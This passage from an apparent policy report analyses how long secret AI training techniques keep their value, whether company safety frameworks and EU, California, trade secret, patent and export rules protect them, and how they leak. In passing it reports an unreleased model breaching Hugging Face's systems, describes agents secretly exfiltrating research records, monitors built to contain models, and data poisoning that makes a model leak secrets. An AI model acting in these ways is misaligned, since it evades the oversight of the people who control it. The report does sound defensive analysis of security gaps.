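But the papers report the experiments that worked and leave out most of the failures, and often the larger runs that later confirmed the result. Repeating a successful experiment takes few resources for somebody who knows which one to repeat, as a thief with the research record would. The catalogue also contains only published techniques, so it omits any that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret.

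The computation needed to develop innovations has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That is still a small amount for a leading company, but it would rule out many of the groups that could have found the earlier techniques.

### How fast the field improves

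The eight-month halving time that RAND cites is now mostly history. Newer estimates disagree widely, partly because they measure different things.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four earlier estimates to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 log points), with a plausible range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. This figure is based mainly on the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on hard science questions. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also looks at the cost of running models and gets about 3-fold. For training, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds 4-fold to 8-fold in two families of Meta's models, depending on the method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10-fold for all training, including post-training, with an 80 per cent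 range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls after the first model reaches it. The lowest figure comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), which studies a public contest to train a small model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. The contest holds the data and approximate model size constant.

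| Source | What it measures | Growth per year | Time to halve the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Gundlach | Training a small model on fixed data | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, mainly running models | 2.5× | 9 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3× | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training, two model families | 4× to 8× | 4 to 6 months |
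| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 4 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level | 60× | 2 months |

The last column converts a technique's compute savings into time. A technique that halves the compute needed puts its owner one halving time ahead, which is nine months at Tadepalli's rate and less than four at Epoch AI's. The owner keeps that lead for as long as the technique stays secret and nothing replaces it. So the faster the field moves, the shorter the lead a given technique provides, even if nobody steals or rediscovers it.

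Only MIRI's figure describes a follower's position, but it probably overstates the value of techniques. A follower can train on the output of existing, better models, and later models may fit the benchmarks more closely without being much better at anything else. Epoch AI reports that the median across capability levels in MIRI's analysis was only 16-fold.

Researchers also disagree about what drives the improvement. Epoch AI thinks most of it may come from better training data, which companies now filter heavily and often generate with other models. Gundlach's estimates made him doubt this, at least for general language ability, and he puts more weight on how developers use their data. RAND's definition of an insight excludes the datasets themselves. If Epoch AI is right, a company that protects its techniques and weights but gives its curated data only ordinary security leaves a large part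 of its advantage poorly protected. A rival can't reconstruct a billion-dollar dataset from an overheard conversation, so such data may also keep its value longer than an idea does.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold increase in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components one at a time from small transformer models and measured how much more compute training required without each one. Together, the components accounted for less than a 10-fold gain.

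The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold over the range of model sizes they tested. When they extrapolated to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and a new rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more data made up 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

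The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used tiny models, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusion extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. If it holds even roughly, many secrets are worth less to a rival with few chips than to the company that found them. Mertens and colleagues found that private methods matter most for smaller models, which seems to conflict with this. But their developer effects also include fine-tuning, curated data and training on the output of larger models, which the experiments mostly leave out. A rival short of compute would probably gain more from a data or post-training recipe than from a new network design that helps only in enormous training runs.

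The same experiments suggest that stolen techniques provide a smaller combined gain than their separate gains would imply. Multiplying the gains from the separate components predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the components together produced a 7.9-fold improvement. A rival that has already solved some of the same problems in its own way will gain even less.

Secrets are also harder to rediscover when finding them requires large training runs. Epoch AI quotes a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations look good in small runs and fail in large ones. An automated researcher that tests ideas in small runs will produce many techniques that a rival's agents could also find, but learning which ones work at full scale takes chips that few rivals have. A short note recording those results could therefore keep its value longer than the code for any technique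 it lists.

### How techniques spread without theft

Many techniques reach rivals because their inventors publish them. Of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed only five, and Barnett warns that this share is probably too high because developers tend to cite their own work. An analyst quoted in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* says many of the company's methods weren't new, and that its achievement was combining them.

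AI developers may be publishing less complete accounts of their work. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked how much developers disclose about the data, processing and compute behind their models. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The sample is small and covers documentation in general, not techniques specifically, but if leading companies are publishing fewer techniques, the ones they keep secret should hold their value longer.

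Researchers also talk to friends at other companies and change jobs. Epoch AI notes that researchers move both ways between companies with a lot of compute and companies with little, so the companies with more compute learn from the others too.

A product can also reveal a technique. RAND distinguishes a subtle training trick, which may leave no trace in a finished model, from something like a reasoning model, which anyone can notice and try to imitate. Even without technical details, a successful product shows rivals that the goal is reachable and worth the effort. The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 knew only the broad outline of its design, though their version scored about 80 on a standard measure, compared with 90 for the original.

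Of the ways a secret technique can lose its value, independent discovery is the hardest to observe. Researchers at different companies have read the same papers and face the same bottlenecks, so they often try similar things. If two companies make the same discovery and both keep it secret, neither learns that the technique gives it no advantage over the other.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) tries to estimate how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader by any route. In its model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion (knowledge that arrives from the leader) closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. The paper borrows an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a follower four to eight months behind would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the lead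 because the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows. Under these assumptions, diffusion supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80 per cent if it is six, and 58 per cent if it is eight. These figures depend on the assumed lead and catch-up time, and nobody has measured the share directly. They do suggest that much of a follower's progress may come from the leader even without theft.

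### How rivals copied reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 but did not publish the training recipe. By 25 November, 74 days later, DeepSeek had publicly shown a rival preview. A participant in the online discussion *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024) objected that o1-preview was already far behind the full o1, which was still in training when OpenAI made its announcement. DeepSeek had therefore at most matched an older version of OpenAI's model.

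DeepSeek published its paper on the full model, R1, on 22 January 2025, 132 days after OpenAI announced o1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on five of eleven benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Epoch AI guesses that R1 needed about a tenth of o1's training compute.

It remains unclear how much of this was independent work. DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero, which developed problem-solving strategies through reinforcement learning alone. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the researcher Tunstall says that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the recipe suggest it works without OpenAI's outputs. But this kind of reinforcement learning needs a base model that already guesses well. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that DeepSeek admitted the web data behind its base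 model could have included text from OpenAI's or other companies' models. So DeepSeek may have found the method itself and still had some help from its rivals' models.

OpenAI's method for building a reasoning model stayed secret from DeepSeek for a little over four months after OpenAI announced the product. DeepSeek's R1 paper then made the method public. A stronger rival may have needed much less time. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks. The secret lasted longer than either figure, because OpenAI had the method for some time before the announcement, though outsiders don't know how long.

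A few months is a reasonable guess for a major technique that customers can see at work. It is a poor guess for techniques in general, because the known cases include only secrets that came out, not a training trick that one company has used quietly for three years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed. This could be due to rapid copying, or to benchmarks that have become too easy to separate the best models.

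### What automation may change

Nearly all of this evidence is about research done by people. Automation should increase the number of secrets and shorten the time each one keeps its value.

The number of live secrets a company holds is roughly the number it finds each month multiplied by the months each one lasts. Suppose a company makes 10 useful discoveries a month and each lasts a year, so it holds 120. Automated researchers then raise its discoveries to 40 a month. If rivals search no faster, the company ends up holding 480 live secrets. If rivals also search four times as fast and secrets last only three months, it holds 120 again, but replaces all of them every quarter. If rivals only double their pace, secrets last six months and the total is 240.

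The sooner a discovery loses its value, the less time the company has to decide what it is worth. A two-month review is tolerable for a secret that lasts two years but nearly pointless for one that lasts three months.

Duplicated work is a reason to expect a large fall in how long a secret keeps its value. Tadepalli's model includes a term for duplication, because doubling the research effort less than doubles progress when several groups do the same work at once. Companies whose agents run on similar models and have learned from the same literature may duplicate one another's work even more than human researchers do. But agents still need chips, so if the remaining improvements show up only in large experiments, rivals without the hardware will be slow to find them however many agents they run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report arguing that the difficulty of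 dividing and recombining work could cap the progress of even millions of virtual researchers.

How long a secret technique keeps its value also depends on how far behind the rival is. A technique that the leader replaces after three months may still be the best one a rival a year behind could get. A company that stops protecting a discovery once its own engineers have stopped using it may therefore be doing so too early.

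The main datasets end too early to show which effect is larger, because most of the automation came later. Gundlach and colleagues' data on efficiency gains end in 2023, the innovations Barnett analyses come from two 2024 models, and Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025. Epoch AI reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later.

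Companies could collect better data now by recording, for each technique, when their agents or staff found it, how much compute it saved and at what scale, when a rival first published or visibly used it, and when something better replaced it. The gap between the internal discovery and the rival's version will shrink for newer techniques if automation mainly shortens shelf life, whereas it will hold steady while the list grows if automation mainly raises the rate of discovery. Rivals increasingly keep their findings secret, so publication dates would tend to make shelf lives look too long. An auditor with confidential access to several companies' lists could correct for that by checking how often the same technique appears on more than one list.

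## Checking whether existing security rules and laws cover the discoveries

A discovery that keeps its value for only a few months needs protection from the day an agent finds it. Most published security rules name model weights, so a company can comply fully and still guard its discoveries much less carefully than its weights.

- Which capability triggers it? Many companies use security thresholds, which demand stronger security once a model can do some stated thing. A threshold for automated research matters most here.
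- Which asset does it name? "Model weights" means one file and its copies, while "data" could mean nearly everything a company stores.
- Which attacker must the company stop? If the rule gives no answer, the company may prepare only for amateurs.
- Are research results included? A rule can name them, leave them out, or use words loose enough to cover them.

Three of the main documents are voluntary company frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The other two come from governments. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft, and the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. California's SB 53, in force since January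 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

| Rule | Trigger | Asset named | Attacker to stop | Research results included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models that could replace its research staff, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress | "theft of model weights" | The strongest plausible attackers, including leading states | Not named, but planned logging of research could help protect them |
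| OpenAI | A model as useful as a mid-career research engineer for every researcher | "systems and data" | "external and internal adversaries" | Not named, but the wording could cover them |
| Google | A critical level of ability in machine-learning research | "model weights" | Depends on the recommended security level | No |
| EU Code | A model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | "unreleased model parameters" | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the company expects | No |
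| SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, from a developer with revenue above $500 million | "unreleased model weights" | "internal or external parties" | No |

### Research thresholds that protect only weights

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase. METR's central estimate for October, about twice the earlier pace, is already close to that doubling.

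Past the threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither its products nor the theft of its model weights would make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That argument would not have to cover someone who steals a training method and uses it to build a dangerous model.

The reason for the threshold therefore doesn't fully match the asset it protects, which is the model's weights. Anthropic worries that very fast research could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, and stolen discoveries could contribute to both. The focus on weights is still reasonable, because a thief with the weights of a model that can replace a research staff could automate research too. In the two-company example, one good theft of weights did more damage than one theft of discoveries. This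 argument is much weaker if an intruder stays for months and copies each new result.

Anthropic expects the recommendation to require roughly RAND's level 4 for weights. That level only partly covers attackers backed by a leading state, because it is meant to stop only such a state's routine operations. Anthropic presents this as advice for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. It suggests that earlier, less demanding thresholds may be sensible but has not set any for automated research.

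Anthropic's plan for itself is worded more broadly. It includes ambitious security research to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, and a goal called "eyes on everything", under which the company intends to collect logs of "all critical AI-development activities" in one place and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This monitoring could detect someone copying a research record even if no weights were involved. But the collected logs would themselves be a very complete research record, and the plan sets no security level for them.

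Anthropic's broadest wording is in an older plan, from October 2024, which appears on the web page where the company keeps the history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The plan describes controls on employees' access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings that govern a training run) and monitoring of access to weights and "high value IP". Those phrases plainly cover discoveries. However, Anthropic called the plan non-binding, and in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, who are among the people best placed to steal an idea, from the scope of the security standard that the plan was meant to meet.

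Google's rules have a similar gap. Google sets critical levels for research ability because a model that speeds up AI development could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. Once a model reaches such a level, Google's conditions for continuing include security measures "applied to the model weights". The company can also accept weaker security if it judges it adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. Matching others gives discoveries little protection if the whole industry neglects them.

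Google can also use evidence of how much its own research has accelerated to decide whether it has reached the threshold. The company may therefore learn that automation is producing discoveries faster, and under the framework it would respond by protecting the model that found them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version, welcomes a new "Security Level 2+" standard but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

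Strong protection for weights also protects discoveries to some extent, since an attacker who cannot enter the company's network cannot easily take either. But some of the best defences for weights depend on the size of the file. When Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than 11 days, giving defenders time to notice, while copying a 100-kilobyte description of a new training method would take a tenth of a second.

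### Broader wording at OpenAI

OpenAI's description of the assets to be protected is the broadest of the three companies', and its lower research threshold, called High, comes earlier than Anthropic's. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September sounds much like that assistant.

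High research ability triggers a set of security controls. These limit access to "systems and data" based on each person's job and need to know, and require access logs and regular outside audits. The controls draw on general information-security standards such as ISO 27001, which cover many kinds of information, so an auditor could reasonably apply them all to a folder of experimental results.

However, an auditor would struggle to decide whether the protection was strong enough, because OpenAI names no class of attacker and sets no security level. Basic access controls and a defence against a foreign intelligence service could both fit the text. Anthropic's wording is narrower but easier to audit.

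The higher threshold, called Critical, applies to fully automated AI research. One sign of reaching it is that OpenAI can make a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework doesn't define those controls, so OpenAI could write them to cover discoveries before it reaches the threshold.

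OpenAI is already revising the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite in August, after one of the company's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

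The interim measures in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) apply to the places where research happens. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, and more barriers between risky work and the internet. Automated monitors check for unauthorised access and data theft, among other things, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

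OpenAI designed these measures mainly to contain its own models, but they should also help prevent theft, because barriers that stop an agent from escaping make it harder to steal research records. The criterion for applying the strictest security is less suitable for protecting discoveries. OpenAI requires that security for work involving its Astra models because they may have reached a critical level of hacking ability. A model that was excellent at research but mediocre at hacking could make equally valuable discoveries under weaker protection.

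### The duties in Europe and California

The EU Code comes close to covering only model weights. A company that signs it must define which attackers its security should stop, then adopt specific protections for unreleased weights. These duties end once the company publicly releases or securely deletes the weights, even though the techniques used to train the model may still be secret and useful for the next one.

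The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for the weights themselves, since a thief could download better ones for free, but it makes less sense when a company's current model is behind and its agents have just found a much cheaper way to train the next one.

The AI Act itself offers slightly more support for protecting algorithms. Its operative text covers the model and its physical infrastructure, but recital 115, one of the explanatory passages at the front, suggests "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". Recitals create no duties of their own, but regulators and courts use them to interpret the text, so a regulator who wanted developers to protect algorithms as part of protecting the model could cite this one.

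SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. Theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, and the definition doesn't mention theft of discoveries.

Two other parts of SB 53 could apply to discoveries. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. That could cover an agent that secretly sends out a research record, if the result were catastrophic enough. Developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company chose to promise protection for discoveries in its SB 53 framework, it would be legally required to keep that promise.

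OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for both sets of rules, shows how one developer interprets them. Its security programme protects "critical assets, including model weights, training data, and customer data". The word "including" means that discoveries could also count as critical assets, and naming training data is useful if Epoch AI is right that better data drives much of the progress in efficiency. But the document's specific measures mostly concern weights and access to them.

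Compute thresholds also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples in a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, which is below California's threshold. A thief with good enough techniques could build an equally capable model that the rule no longer covers.

### Calls for better guidelines

New proposals still focus mostly on weights. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes 23 recommendations. One is that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other federal bodies agree on security guidelines for protecting weights from theft and test them in a government facility.

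This is a good idea but an incomplete one. Companies currently interpret phrases such as "adequate security" for themselves, and a working facility would show which measures are practical. But although Fist and colleagues are writing about automated research, none of their 23 recommendations mentions the techniques it produces. The closest are a proposal to counter unauthorised distillation and a general one for intelligence agencies to counter threats to American AI companies. The guidelines could cover discoveries at little extra cost if their drafters included them from the start, since many of the same people and facilities would be involved.

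In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher wrote that security for algorithmic secrets was probably more neglected than security for weights. The rules in the table support that view. RAND has since published a scale of insight security levels, but none of the five documents uses it.

### What trade secret law requires

Ordinary commercial law fills part of the gap. The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects almost any business, scientific or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because other people don't know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, uses a similar test, and members of the World Trade Organization, including China, have agreed to protect secrets on much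 the same terms.

These definitions do not require a human author or inventor. American law defines the owner as whoever has rightful title to the secret, and EU law defines the holder as whoever lawfully controls it. A company whose agents find a better training method can therefore own a trade secret that no employee has yet read. If the agents run on another company's model, the contract with that company may affect who owns the result and what the customer may do with it.

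Trade secret law can also cover negative results. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American states' trade secret laws, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process does not work. A log of failed training experiments fits that example very well.

The requirement of reasonable measures is much easier to meet than RAND's higher security levels. Courts look for measures such as confidentiality agreements, passwords, limits on access and warnings that material is secret. They don't expect a company to withstand a foreign intelligence service. Winning a trade secret case is therefore weak evidence that a company's security was good enough for the threat.

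A company can still lose this protection through carelessness. It weakens its claim if it lets agents post results to outside services without confidentiality terms, or gives every contractor access to the whole record. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports allow the company to withhold information if sharing it would endanger its "legal right to treat it as confidential", though it expects this to be uncommon.

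A company that sues over a trade secret must say what the secret is, and California requires it to do so with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence about the secret from the other side. This is hard with machine-made discoveries if they are in a huge log that thousands of agents produced and nobody has sorted. The company might know that somebody copied 50 gigabytes but have little idea which valuable techniques were inside.

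### Independent discovery and slow courts

Trade secret law allows anyone to discover a secret technique independently or to work it out by studying a lawfully obtained product. The exception for independent discovery becomes more important if automation leads rivals to make the same discoveries more often.

A defendant could go further and argue that the technique was never a secret. If a commercially available model suggests the same method whenever somebody asks how to reduce memory use during training, the method begins to look readily ascertainable, which would defeat a trade secret claim even against somebody who stole it. Courts have hardly begun to deal with this argument. It should work best against routine improvements and poorly against results that took thousands of chips to confirm.

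Good records help both sides in a trade secret dispute. Dated logs can show that a company found a technique before it hired a rival's former employee, or that the plaintiff's supposed secret came from a public paper. A thief with capable agents could try to rerun the discovery to create plausible records of finding it independently, though the timing would be hard to explain.

After a leak, an American court can order the defendant to stop using the secret. It can award the owner's losses plus any further gains the defendant made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, it can also award an extra sum of up to twice those damages. In extraordinary cases, it can order the seizure of property without warning the defendant. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government is also a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

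These powers work best against an identifiable company with assets or customers within the court's reach. They work badly once the secret is public, because people who learn it innocently have usually done nothing wrong. Courts also often make an order to stop using the secret last only about as long as the head start the thief gained, so an order about a technique that rivals would have found in three months may be short.

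The delay before judgment matters even more. Motorola's case against the Chinese radio maker Hytera concerned documents that engineers took in 2008. Motorola sued in 2017, won a jury verdict in 2020 and waited until 2024 for an appeals court to uphold its trade secret damages. The award was large, but an AI company whose technique stays valuable for six months could not expect a final judgment to restore its lead, even if its case moved many times faster.

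### Why patents and copyright fit poorly

A patent would solve the problem of independent discovery, because it binds everyone who uses the invention, including people who found it themselves. In return, the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. Patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months. An American applicant who files nowhere else can ask to keep the application secret, but only until the office grants the patent.

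If a technique will soon be obsolete, publishing it in a patent may do little harm, since rivals will have something better by the time it appears. But the patent would also be of little use, because it usually takes about two years to be granted. A technique that stays useful for many years is a better candidate for a patent, but publishing it gives more away to rivals. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer in 2019, and its rivals built their models on transformers anyway.

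Patents on training methods are also hard to enforce when the finished model shows no trace of the method used. The owner may never learn that a competitor in another country is using the method, and an American patent would not normally cover training done there.

A more basic obstacle for automated research is that patent law requires a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a natural person can be an inventor under American law, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office told its examiners to treat AI systems as tools and ask whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that the person had formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention.

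An engineer who designs a new training method and asks an agent to write the code can probably meet that test, but one who asks agents to make training cheaper and finds a surprising solution the next morning probably cannot. Many cases fall between these, such as when a person suggests half the idea or picks one promising result out of fifty. Still, as AI systems do more of the research, a company can patent fewer of the discoveries they make.

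Copyright protects the code or text that expresses a method, not the method itself, so a rival can write its own version. A US appeals court also held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work whose sole author is a machine cannot be copyrighted. This could matter after a leak, because a copyright takedown notice is usually the quickest way to get stolen code off a public website. A company may have a weak basis for sending one if its agents wrote the code without much human contribution.

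An invention can sometimes still be patented after it leaks. American law gives an inventor a year to file after a thief makes the invention public, and the European Patent Convention gives six months if the disclosure was an evident abuse. These grace periods could help with a lasting technique that a person helped invent, but they don't make the information secret again.

### Export controls on weights and techniques

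Export controls stop people from sending listed goods or knowledge abroad without government permission. In January 2025 the American government issued the first control on AI weights, covering unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

That short-lived rule shows why weights are easier to control. An official can ask how much compute a model used and whether its weights are public. Techniques have no similar measure, and foreign rivals would learn what to look for from a list of important ones. The American rules do cover "technology", meaning the knowledge needed to develop or make listed items, including advanced chips. A discovery about chip design may therefore need a licence, while a general method for training language models does not. Separate restrictions apply to embargoed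 countries, blacklisted organisations and some military uses.

Adding training methods to the list would burden AI companies. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so they might need licences before their own staff could read the agents' results. Because published information is generally outside the controls, companies would also have a reason to publish methods that the controls were meant to keep secret.

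China has been more willing to list techniques in its export controls. In 2020 it restricted exports of the technology behind personalised recommendations, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already published in papers or open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

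The Chinese draft fits discoveries better because it covers technology, of which weights are only one possible form. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance while the final list is pending. But a licensing system mainly restrains companies and employees who intend to obey it. It does little to stop spies, and officials can't license a discovery that the company hasn't noticed.

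After a leak, prosecutors can use export law to add criminal charges against the person who sent the information abroad. The American government can also impose sanctions on foreigners who commit serious trade secret theft, and can restrict a company's access to American technology. Restricting access to chips may do more than a court order against a rival overseas, because the rival needs chips to use the techniques. The rival would still have the knowledge, but the restrictions can limit how large a model it trains. They will be least effective for the discoveries that save the most compute, because the rival needs fewer chips to use those.

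## Tracing the ways discoveries can leak

The law mostly applies after a secret has leaked, so a company has to rely on preventing leaks. Limiting outgoing data protects discoveries far less than it protects weights, and some discoveries leak without passing through a computer.

### Two terabytes and one kilobyte

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, compares how much data a thief would have to take to steal model weights or research ideas. The weights of a leading model take up about 2 terabytes, while the most valuable ideas from a month of research take up about 1 kilobyte, or roughly 170 words of English. Dean writes that stealing the ideas needs around a million times less bandwidth, but these figures give a ratio of 2 billion (2 × 10^12 bytes divided by 10^3 bytes).

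The kilobyte figure comes from Dean's definition of good security, not from a measurement. Dean imagines ranking everything a company learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes. The company counts as secure against a given attacker if there is a 95 per cent chance that no more than 1 of those 10 kilobytes gets out. Nobody has shown that a rival could do much with a leaked kilobyte, and some techniques need thousands of lines of code, though even that much code is tiny compared with a weight file.

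Suppose a company lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave the systems that hold its secrets. Copying out 2 terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) puts the upper end of achievable compression at 100-fold, which would cut the time to 20 days.

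| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB | 2,000 days |
| Weights compressed 100-fold | 20 GB | 20 days |
| Research record of 4 billion tokens | 16 GB | 16 days |
| Training pipeline of 50,000 lines of code | 2 MB | 3 minutes |
| The month's most important ideas | 1 KB | Under 0.1 seconds |

(The sizes of the record and the pipeline assume 4 bytes per token and 40 bytes per line.)

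The cap protects the weights well even after extreme compression, because defenders have almost three weeks to notice the transfer. It gives a large research record some protection, although text compresses well and a thief could steal just the most useful parts. It does not protect a single technique, because the company would have to limit outgoing data to 50 bytes a day to make 1 kilobyte take 20 days to leak.

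### People who can remember the secret

Some of the most valuable insights are also among the easiest to pass on. Participants in RAND's workshop told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea like the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND sees no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its most important secrets will be too large to leak easily.

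Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading American company had fairly broad access to its algorithmic secrets in 2025 and could probably reproduce them from memory. About as many could work with the weights, but an employee can't memorise a weight file and would have to get it past the cap.

The number of people who know about a discovery matters because one dishonest employee may be enough to leak it. If each of n people independently has a probability p of passing secrets to a rival, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

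| People with access | p = 0.05% | p = 0.5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 200 | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 5% | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 18% |

Dean assumes that 0.5 per cent of insiders are spies or coerced employees, rising to 1 per cent in 2026. The starting figure roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. Dean therefore thinks a leading company would probably still have at least one spy or coerced employee after cutting access to 200 people. The true rate at AI companies is unknown, and a wartime weapons project may be a poor guide. At a tenth of Dean's starting rate, a company with 1,000 insiders would still have a 39 per cent chance of a leak, but one with 100 insiders would be fairly safe.

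These figures cover only deliberate betrayal. An honest researcher can also give a secret away by answering a friendly question at a conference, and no background check would prevent that.

### RAND's 44 routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways someone could obtain an algorithmic insight without permission. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and added six. Each had to meet several criteria, including being feasible and requiring its own defences.

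| Category | What it covers | Routes | New for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Software flaws that let an attacker control a machine | 3 | 0 |
| Misusing credentials | Stolen or exposed passwords and keys | 3 | 0 |
| Undermining access controls | Weaknesses in the system that decides who gets in | 2 | 0 |
| Bypassing access controls | Wrongly configured systems and poorly guarded copies | 2 | 0 |
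| Attacks specific to AI | Flaws in AI software, and models that reveal secrets | 5 | 1 |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates | 7 | 2 |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | Surveillance, eavesdropping, compromised devices | 9 | 2 |
| Physical access | Stolen equipment, break-ins | 9 | 1 |
| Supply chain | Compromised suppliers, equipment and shared software | 4 | 0 |

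Five of the six additions depend on what people know, say or display. They are the risk from former employees, elicitation (drawing out secrets in a conversation that seems innocent), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later passes secrets to the attacker.

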